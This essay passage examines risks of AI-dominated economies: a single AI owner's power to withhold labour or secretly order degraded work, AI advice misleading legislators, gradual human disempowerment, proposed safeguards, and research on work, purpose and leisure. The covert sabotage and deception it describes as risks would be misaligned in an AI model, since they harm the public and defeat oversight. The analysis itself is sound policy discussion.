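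Carvalho points out that a company which supplied most of a country's labour could withdraw it, as a national union might in a strike, or deny it to particular firms and people. Human strikers lose their wages and need thousands of people to agree, whereas the owner of a single AI system could stop a country's hospitals and payments with one instruction and lose little. Secretly ordering the AI to work badly might be enough, and a ministry would find it hard to prove.

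Whoever took control of the AI system's owner, whether through a coup, a theft or an ordinary change of chief executive, would gain all of the system's economic power at once. If there were ten separate suppliers, someone would have to win control of most of them to gain the same power.

On the other hand, much of the original argument depends on competition, and a single owner has no competitors. It wouldn't lose business by keeping human judges, human managers or a human veto over important decisions. A legislature would have one company to inspect and one set of rules to write, which is easier than watching ten thousand AI-run firms, and the company couldn't complain that its rivals would ignore the rules. These advantages hold only if no foreign system puts pressure on the owner and the legislature acts while it can still enforce its decisions.

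### Votes, pensioners and helpful AI

People can vote without being economically productive. Most pensioners have stopped working, yet politicians rarely dare to cut their pensions. Even Carvalho, whose worst case has elites abandoning the public, writes that rich countries can neither afford their welfare states nor dismantle them, and gives the American state pension as an example. Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees with Kulveit and colleagues' conclusion but doubts that the link between taxes and representation is crucial. He cites Mitt Romney's remarks about the 47% of Americans who paid no federal income tax. Those people could still vote, and Romney lost the 2012 election.

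Pensioners show that a group can keep its political power without producing anything, but it is less clear that everybody could do so at once. The power of the vote seems to depend less on voters' productivity than on who would enforce the result. A government that ignored an election would need the cooperation of judges, police officers and soldiers, and these are still people who have parents and expect pensions of their own.

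The economist Tyler Cowen raised a different objection, which Mowshowitz quotes: "When were humans ever in control to begin with?" Cowen pointed out that any individual would be helpless if the rest of society united against them, but that this hardly ever happens, and he expects AI systems to keep one another in check too. Mowshowitz replied that the argument doesn't require AI systems to unite. Rivalry between people has never protected monkeys, because monkeys have nothing that the rivals need. The comparison is too strong while people still have votes and property, since competing companies would have reasons to win them over. But Cowen's checks and balances require several powerful systems, so his argument gives little reassurance if there is only one.

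AI could also give citizens more influence. Few voters have time to read a 2,000-page budget, but an AI assistant could read it for them, explain how it affects them and draft an objection. Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates that would represent people in negotiations too fast or complicated for them to follow. Mowshowitz thinks people might ask a well-aligned AI how to prevent disempowerment, though he wouldn't want to depend on it. But an AI delegate would be little help against the company that supplied it.

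### Measuring and protecting influence

Kulveit and colleagues suggest several ways to tell whether people are losing influence. Statisticians could record AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital. They could also track how many major company decisions AI makes, how much it spends without supervision, and how complicated laws have become. Anthropic's 2026 estimate that Claude led 26% of its research and development work is an early measure of this kind, though it covers only one company. Figures for ministries and courts would be more informative about political influence.

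One useful measure, which governments already publish, is the share of their revenue that comes from company taxes. In 2022, that share averaged 11.5% across members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Drago and Laine would see a sign of the intelligence curse if taxes on AI companies and their business customers grew to the share that oil has in Norway or Saudi Arabia, where it provides about 75%. The measure would miss a company that paid hardly any tax, though such a company could be at least as dangerous.

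Mowshowitz objects that knowing about a problem doesn't solve it. Kulveit and colleagues also propose mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and limits on what AI systems may own, but they expect these rules to be mostly stopgaps. The more a rule reduces output, the more firms gain by evading it, and a country that adopts it alone may fall behind others. Mowshowitz adds that overseers who slow things down are likely to lose their jobs, which gives them another reason to approve whatever the AI decides.

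Some proposals from 2026 would give the public power over the companies. Bernie Sanders's bill for a public fund would let an independent commission block harmful decisions by the largest AI companies. It would also tie payments to the public to those companies' success, which might discourage the commission from using its power. The European Commission's cases over Android and WhatsApp are more modest, but they could make it easier for people to switch between AI assistants, which Carvalho considers necessary for keeping AI democratic.

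Carvalho also wants competition authorities to return to an older purpose. John Sherman, the senator behind the first American antitrust law in 1890, argued that people who reject an emperor "should not submit to an autocrat of trade". Authorities now look mainly at a firm's share of one market, while Carvalho wants them to measure control over the whole economy. In his example, someone buys 51% of a $100 billion company, which buys 51% of ten smaller companies, each of which buys 51% of ten more. They then control all 111 companies but are entitled to only about 30% of the profits.

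Carvalho would protect legislatures by choosing some of their members by lot, as ancient Athens chose many of its officials. These members would owe nothing to donors. They would also know less about government, but he thinks this will matter less once AI can supply the expertise. However, if legislators depended on advice from an AI supplied by a company they were meant to regulate, the company could easily mislead them.

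Last, he proposes that democracies outside the United States build their own AI systems. These would be expensive and probably worse than the leading ones. But a country whose own system could keep its hospitals, courts and tax office running would be much harder to threaten with a strike.

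## Purpose and daily life without competitive work

Someone who had a good income and lived under a government that still answered to its voters would escape most of the harms described so far, but would still have to find something to do. Since the 1930s, psychologists have studied what else people lose when they lose a job. Philosophers have asked whether people could live well if machines did everything better.

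### What a job gives besides pay

The psychologist Marie Jahoda argued that a job gives people five things besides pay: a structure for their day and week, contact with people outside the family, a part in a purpose larger than their own, status and regular activity. She thought people need all five, and that hobbies and volunteering rarely provide enough of them. PsyPost's *New research uncovers the psychology burden of being unemployed* (2019) quotes the psychologist Andrea Zechmann, who adds competence, the feeling of being able to meet a challenge. Even unskilled jobs seem to help. In *The need for work*, a study of 998 people in Germany, unskilled manual workers reported more of Jahoda's benefits than people without jobs.

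Paul, Scholl and colleagues (2023), in *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health*, combined 106 studies of the five benefits of work on Jahoda's list: status, social contact, purpose, structured time and activity. Employed people scored higher than unemployed people on all five. The gap was largest for status, at 0.94 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary), and smallest for social contact, at 0.39. People's finances and the five benefits together accounted for 19% of the variation in mental health. Finances had the largest separate effect, followed by purpose, structured time and status. Social contact and activity added very little.

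These are correlations, and depression can cause job loss as well as result from it. But the finding about money is evidence against Jahoda's view that modern welfare states had made poverty a minor part of the harm of unemployment.

### Marienthal after the factory closed

Jahoda based her list partly on fieldwork in Marienthal, an Austrian factory village whose textile mill closed in 1929. In *Marienthal*, first published in 1933, Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel found that 358 of the 478 families had nobody in work and lived on unemployment relief.

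The men had unlimited time but did less with it than before, and Jahoda and colleagues called this leisure a "tragic gift". Library loans fell by 49% in two years, although the library had stopped charging for them. From a hidden window, the researchers counted how often people stopped as they walked along the main street around noon. Of 68 men, 39 stopped at least three times, compared with 3 of 32 women. Most men no longer carried a watch. One man who was asked to record what he did each hour wrote only "in the meantime midday comes around" for part of the morning.

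The women's days still had structure, because their households needed them. They cooked, mended clothes and looked after children, and the researchers described them as "merely unpaid". Yet many missed the company at the mill and wanted to go back, even though they used to do the housework late at night after their shifts. One said she wanted to return not only for the money, but also because a person stuck at home "isn't really alive".

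Marienthal was also desperately poor. On the day before relief payments, 19 of 38 schoolchildren had no packed lunch or only dry bread, and on the day after, only two did. The families the researchers called unbroken had an average of 34 schillings a month for each adult, counting a child as a fraction of an adult. Resigned families had 30, despairing ones 25 and apathetic ones 19. Any paid work could end the relief payments, which discouraged people from doing anything useful. One man lost his relief for earning a little by playing the mouth organ.

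The men of Marienthal lacked work, money and permission to earn, and the study can't separate the effects of the three. It does suggest that free time alone won't make people read, study or organise, which matters when planning for a world without work. The theatre club showed signs of recovery, putting on four productions in the year the mill closed and ten the next, when the first shock had passed.

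Ninety years later, Austria's employment service offered a job to everyone in the municipality who had been out of work for a long time. *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (Kasy and Lehner, 2025) reports on the first 62 participants. Half of them, chosen at random, started four months before the others. The early starters felt more active, more recognised and better about their lives. But their income was also €392 a month higher on average, so this experiment doesn't separate the effects of work from those of money either.

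### Separating work from money

Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) separated the effects of work and income in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*. They randomly divided 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh into three groups. One group got a two-month part-time job, walking round the camp four times a day and recording what the neighbours were doing. Another got the same money without the job, and the third got only a small fee for answering surveys. The job raised an index of well-being by 0.21, while the money alone raised it by 0.06, too little to distinguish from no effect. At the end, 69% of the workers were willing to work another week without pay.

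The job took only about two and a half hours a day, three days a week, so it did little to reduce idleness. Hussam and colleagues found little sign that company or feeling useful to the community explained the benefit. The clearest change was that workers felt more valuable to their families. An earlier version of the paper reports that the gains were concentrated among men, which fits this explanation if families expected men in particular to earn. The refugees had fled mass violence and could not legally take formal jobs, and Hussam and colleagues warn against applying the numbers elsewhere.

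### Stigma and retirement

Retirement is a way to study the stigma of unemployment, because nobody expects a retired person to have a job. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2011), in *Changing Identity*, followed Germans from working age into retirement. When 696 long-term unemployed people retired, their average life satisfaction rose from 6.12 to 6.47 on a 0 to 10 scale, though their days hardly changed and their household income rose by only about 6%. Among people who retired from jobs, average life satisfaction was almost the same before (7.17) and after (7.16).

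After adjusting for health, income and other changes, the researchers found that long-term unemployed men gained about 0.4 points more when they retired than men who retired from jobs. Women who had not been unemployed earlier in life showed almost no difference. VoxEU's *How retiring makes unemployed happier*, a column on the study, concludes that lost identity seems to cause most of the lasting psychological harm of unemployment. That may go a little too far, since retirement also ends dealings with the employment office, which could itself be a relief.

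Hetschko and colleagues cite other evidence that stigma matters. In Britain, the gap in well-being between employed and unemployed people narrows in regions where unemployment is high. In another study, long-term unemployed people felt about as good over the course of a day as employed people, since leisure is usually more pleasant than work, but they still rated their lives as a whole much lower.

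In Paul and colleagues' review, retired people lacked Jahoda's five benefits about as much as unemployed people did, and had even less social contact. But they had nearly as much status as employed people, and were much better off financially than the unemployed. If most retirees can be content with so little structure and company, poverty and stigma probably explain more of the misery of unemployment than idleness does. That is encouraging for a society that could pay everyone and expected nobody to work. But the experience of retirees is weaker evidence about how people of 25 would fare, who would have no career to look back on and perhaps seventy years to fill.

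### What happens when people are given money

The largest recent American cash trial came out of the debate about AI and jobs. University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study* reports that OpenAI provided $24 million of the almost $40 million that OpenResearch gave to participants. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,000 people on low incomes who received $1,000 a month for three years with 2,000 who received $50 a month.

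Those who got the larger sum reported higher well-being in the first year, but after that they were no better off on these measures than the comparison group. Their income from other sources fell by about $2,000 a year relative to that group, about a sixth of what they received. Vivalt and colleagues found no sign that they replaced the lost work with other productive activities. Rest and time with family may still have been valuable, even if economists don't count them as productive.

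Swedish lottery prizes are close to random gifts of wealth. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed 3,362 players 5 to 22 years after a draw. Each $100,000 won raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, which is less than a tenth of a point on a ten-point scale if a standard deviation is two points. The gain did not fade, but the effects on happiness and mental health were too small to distinguish from zero.

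Lottery winners also mostly kept working. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2017) found that a win reduced earnings modestly but permanently. Its model implies that an extra dollar reduces lifetime earnings by 17 cents for a 20-year-old and 4 cents for a 60-year-old. One reason winners kept working is surely that $100,000 is too little to retire on at 20. But these studies don't support the idea that unearned money ruins people's lives or makes them much happier.

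### Why none of this tests a world without work

All of these studies took place in economies that still needed human work. A lottery winner who gets bored can look for a job. The American participants knew their payments would stop after three years, and 58% had jobs at the start, according to Pathways to Work, a US government review of research on employment programmes. A retired nurse can feel that she has earned her pension, and younger nurses still do the job that gave her a role in society.

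It is hard to say whether life would be better or worse if nobody's work were needed. The stigma of not working would probably weaken, since it is difficult to look down on people for something true of everyone. Jahoda and colleagues suspected that despair was delayed in the village they studied because the whole village lost its work together, and people compare themselves with those around them. Company might also be easier to find, because friends would be free on weekdays.

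People could find it much harder to feel needed. A grandfather who collects his granddaughter from school is useful partly because her parents are at work. If they were at home, or if a machine could collect her more safely, his only reason to go would be that he and his granddaughter enjoyed the walk. The women of Marienthal kept their sense of time because they had cooking and mending that only they could do, but a system that ran the economy could presumably do that work too. People in such an economy might therefore feel less ashamed than today's unemployed, but also less needed than today's pensioners.

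### Chess and Go after the machines won

Chess and Go players already live with machines that play better than they do. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in history, by four games to one in 2016. People kept playing. By the end of 2022, a chess program on a phone could beat the world champion, and Chess.com had 100 million registered members.

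Professional Go players also made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. In the 2023 study *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a strong Go program to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They compared the chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's choice. After these programs appeared, players more often tried moves that nobody had recorded before, and those new moves were better than new moves used to be.

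Sukwoong Choi and colleagues, in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, examined about 750,000 moves by professional Go players from the years around the release of AI Go programs. Moves improved most early in the game, when it is hardest to calculate where a move will lead, and younger players improved more than older ones. Professionals were therefore still learning and inventing, though much of what they learned came from programs they could no longer hope to beat.

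Lee Sedol, by contrast, retired in 2019, explaining that even if he became the best player in the world, there was now something he could not defeat. For him, part of the point had been to play Go better than anyone or anything. New players know from the first lesson that this is impossible, so regret like his may be worst in the generation that lives through the change.

Chess and Go are good evidence that people can care about an activity in which machines surpass them, but not that they could feel the same about work meant to help someone. Several conditions make it easier to keep caring about the games. Organisers keep machines out, search players for phones and check for suspiciously perfect moves. Sponsors and spectators pay the leading professionals with money earned elsewhere in the economy, and nearly everyone else plays at their own expense. Most importantly, winning a game of Go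 was never a service that someone else needed. A doctor who learns that a machine treats her patients better can't reasonably ask the hospital to keep it out so that she can go on enjoying medicine.

### Keynes on leisure

In his 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in advanced countries would rise four- to eightfold within a century. He thought people might then work 15 hours a week, and that their lasting problem would be how to use their freedom to live "wisely and agreeably and well". Keynes admired people who could enjoy things directly, without always treating today as preparation for tomorrow.

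He did not expect this to be easy, because habit and instinct had prepared people to struggle for a living. He gave the example of rich men's wives who had lost their traditional tasks and found nothing to replace them. He saw the short working week partly as a remedy, since he thought most people would need some work to be content.

Keynes predicted income roughly correctly but was badly wrong about working hours, perhaps partly because, as he himself suggested, the desire to be ahead of other people may have no limit.

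A common worry about such a future is that achievement loses its point if a system could do the same thing instantly. This hardly affects Keynes's ideal, because someone who loves swimming in the sea or talking to an old friend isn't trying to produce anything a machine could produce for her. But it does undermine his remedy of three hours of work a day. That might keep people content if the work were useful, but it might feel like a punishment if everyone knew the work was unnecessary because a system could finish it in a second. The refugees in Bangladesh valued a small job that researchers had created for them, which suggests that made-up work can help. But they were paid, and their families needed the money.

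### Danaher on games

In his 2019 book *Automation and Utopia*, the philosopher John Danaher argues that paid work is bad for many people because it gives employers too much power over them and distributes rewards unfairly, so he would welcome its automation. He worries more about automation outside work, because if machines also make the discoveries and solve the social problems, people have less and less effect on the world.

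Danaher considers merging people with machines so that they can keep up, but prefers what he calls a virtual utopia, a life built around activities whose stakes people mostly set for themselves, such as games, crafts and sport. This doesn't require a headset. He draws on the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Golf, for example, requires players to get the ball into the hole with clubs, although they could carry it there.

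This answers the worry about instant achievement more directly than Keynes does. A machine that puts the ball in the hole every time is no use to a golfer, because she wants to do it herself with a club. Marathons are still worth running even though cars have been faster than runners for over a century.

Some achievements matter because of their results. The philosopher Thomas Hurka values games for their difficulty, but holds that an equally difficult achievement is worth more if its goal is good in itself. Finding a cure for malaria, for example, is worth more than solving an equally hard puzzle. If an AI system had already found the cure, a person could still work it out alone, perhaps brilliantly, but doing so would save no lives.

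Suits himself raises a doubt in *The Grasshopper*, where his hero fears that most people would not think life worth living if they believed they were only playing games. Danaher can reply, correctly, that few people's jobs today involve anything like curing malaria. But people need bus drivers and cooks every day, and a life of games would also have to replace being needed in this way.

Team activities might replace some of what people lose without work. If three members of a string quartet want to play with people rather than an AI, they need their cellist. The quartet gives her structure, company, skill, status and three people who need her on Tuesday evenings. That comes close to Jahoda's full list of what employment provides beyond pay, although the others rely on her for an evening's music rather than for their health.

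### Bostrom on purposes that survive

Bostrom's 2024 book *Deep Utopia* distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which nobody needs to work for a living, from deep redundancy, in which hardly any effort is useful for anything. Advanced enough technology could remove much of the practical reason for what people might expect to do without jobs, such as exercise, shopping, learning and raising children. A pill could replace exercise, a machine could choose better presents, and a change to the brain could replace years of study. Most of today's hobbies would then lose a practical reason that people hardly notice.

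Bostrom thinks much of what makes life worthwhile would remain without competitive work. People could still feel pleasure, have worthwhile experiences, such as understanding or beauty, and do things for their own sake. They could also give themselves artificial purposes, as a climber does by deciding to reach a summit without oxygen. Other people can give someone a purpose too. If a man's friend would be delighted to see him finish a marathon by his own effort, he has a reason to train that doesn't depend on his choice alone.

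Purposes that come from people's ties to one another are the least threatened by AI that outperforms humans. Suppose a woman promises her dying father that she will tend his grave. Even if a robot could keep the grave tidier, only she can fulfil her promise. The same is true of taking part in a religious ceremony or honouring a tradition, when it matters that a particular person does it. A more capable system would not change this, because who does it is part of the aim.

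These purposes, like the market for human-made goods that might keep some people employed, last only while other people care who does a thing. If a child came to prefer a machine's company to her father's, he would lose a purpose that neither he nor the law could restore. Bostrom also considers changing human minds so that people never get bored, which would solve the problem, but many people would refuse it.

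The worry about instant achievement therefore seems right when people want a result and don't care how it comes about, and a decent person should be glad to lose such a project to something that does it better. But the worry seems wrong about the cellist, the climber and the daughter. Nobody knows whether aims like theirs are enough for most people over a whole life. The evidence from retirement suggests they might be, but Marienthal suggests that people won't find them automatically.

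### Losing work and losing control

Losing work and losing control can happen separately. A pensioner in a democracy does no paid work, but she can vote, move house, change her bank and take her landlord to court. A worker with only one possible employer has plenty of work but very little say over its terms, including her pay. A single dominant AI system could bring both losses together, leaving people with no need to work and no means of changing the rules they live under.

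Suppose a man has an ample income and spends his time building wooden boats with friends. The system's owner then decides to use the harbour for a power station, or to make the man's income conditional on not criticising the owner. Unless the government can still overrule the owner, the man has to accept the decision. Building boats is still as good a purpose as before, but he can pursue it only as long as the owner permits it.

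Keynes, Danaher and Bostrom mostly discuss what people would do once their practical problems were solved, and their answers are much less reassuring if somebody can take away that security at will. Losing work could also make it harder for people to keep control. In Marienthal, membership of the Social Democratic Party fell by a third between 1927 and 1931. Subscriptions to its main newspaper fell by 60%, although unemployed people could buy it at a reduced price. Christian Fleck, in his introduction to *Marienthal*, recalls that many socialists and social scientists had expected unemployment to cause rebellion. Instead, people became resigned. Poverty was probably part of the reason, so a comfortable population might stay more active, or might see even less reason to take part.

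Surveys of well-being might not reveal a loss of control. The index that Hussam and colleagues used included how far the refugees felt in control of their own lives, and the job improved that too. Yet the law still barred them from formal employment, the authorities still restricted their movement, and the job ended after two months.
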